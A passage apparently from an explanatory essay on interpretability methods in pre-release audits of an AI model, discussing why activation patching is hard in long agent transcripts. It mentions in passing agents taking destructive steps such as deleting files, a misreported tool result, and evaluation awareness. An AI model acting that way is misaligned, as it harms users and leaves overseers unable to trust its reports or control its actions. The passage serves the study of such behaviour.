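Long transcripts probably make patching awkward. In the John and Mary experiment, every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. In an agent's session, a small change near the beginning can lead to different commands and results, after which the tokens no longer line up. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added its steering vectors equally at every token, which doesn't require matching tokens between runs. Auditors could avoid part of the problem by editing one detail and keeping the rest of the transcript fixed, much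 as they did when they cut off sessions before a destructive step.

Measuring the result also takes more work. With John and Mary, one run gives a logit difference. Whether an agent deletes a file may become clear only after it has written a long response, and it can act differently on each attempt. At 30 responses per patch, a sweep of 168 patches, as in the John and Mary example, would take 5,040 responses for a single transcript.

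The lack of a hypothesis probably limits the use of DAS in labs, and it is also an obstacle in audits before release. Even patching needs a second prompt, and choosing one requires a guess about what matters.

These explanations don't fully account for the misreported tool result. The researchers had two definite answers, 491 and 492, and could have made a matched prompt by changing the number that the tool returned. They used an attribution graph instead, perhaps because Anthropic already had the software for it. The audits do use matched prompts elsewhere, to derive the vectors for evaluation awareness.

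CHIVE might make exact patching easier, because each edit that changes a behaviour gives the researcher two similar prompts with different outcomes, which are the starting point for an activation patching experiment.
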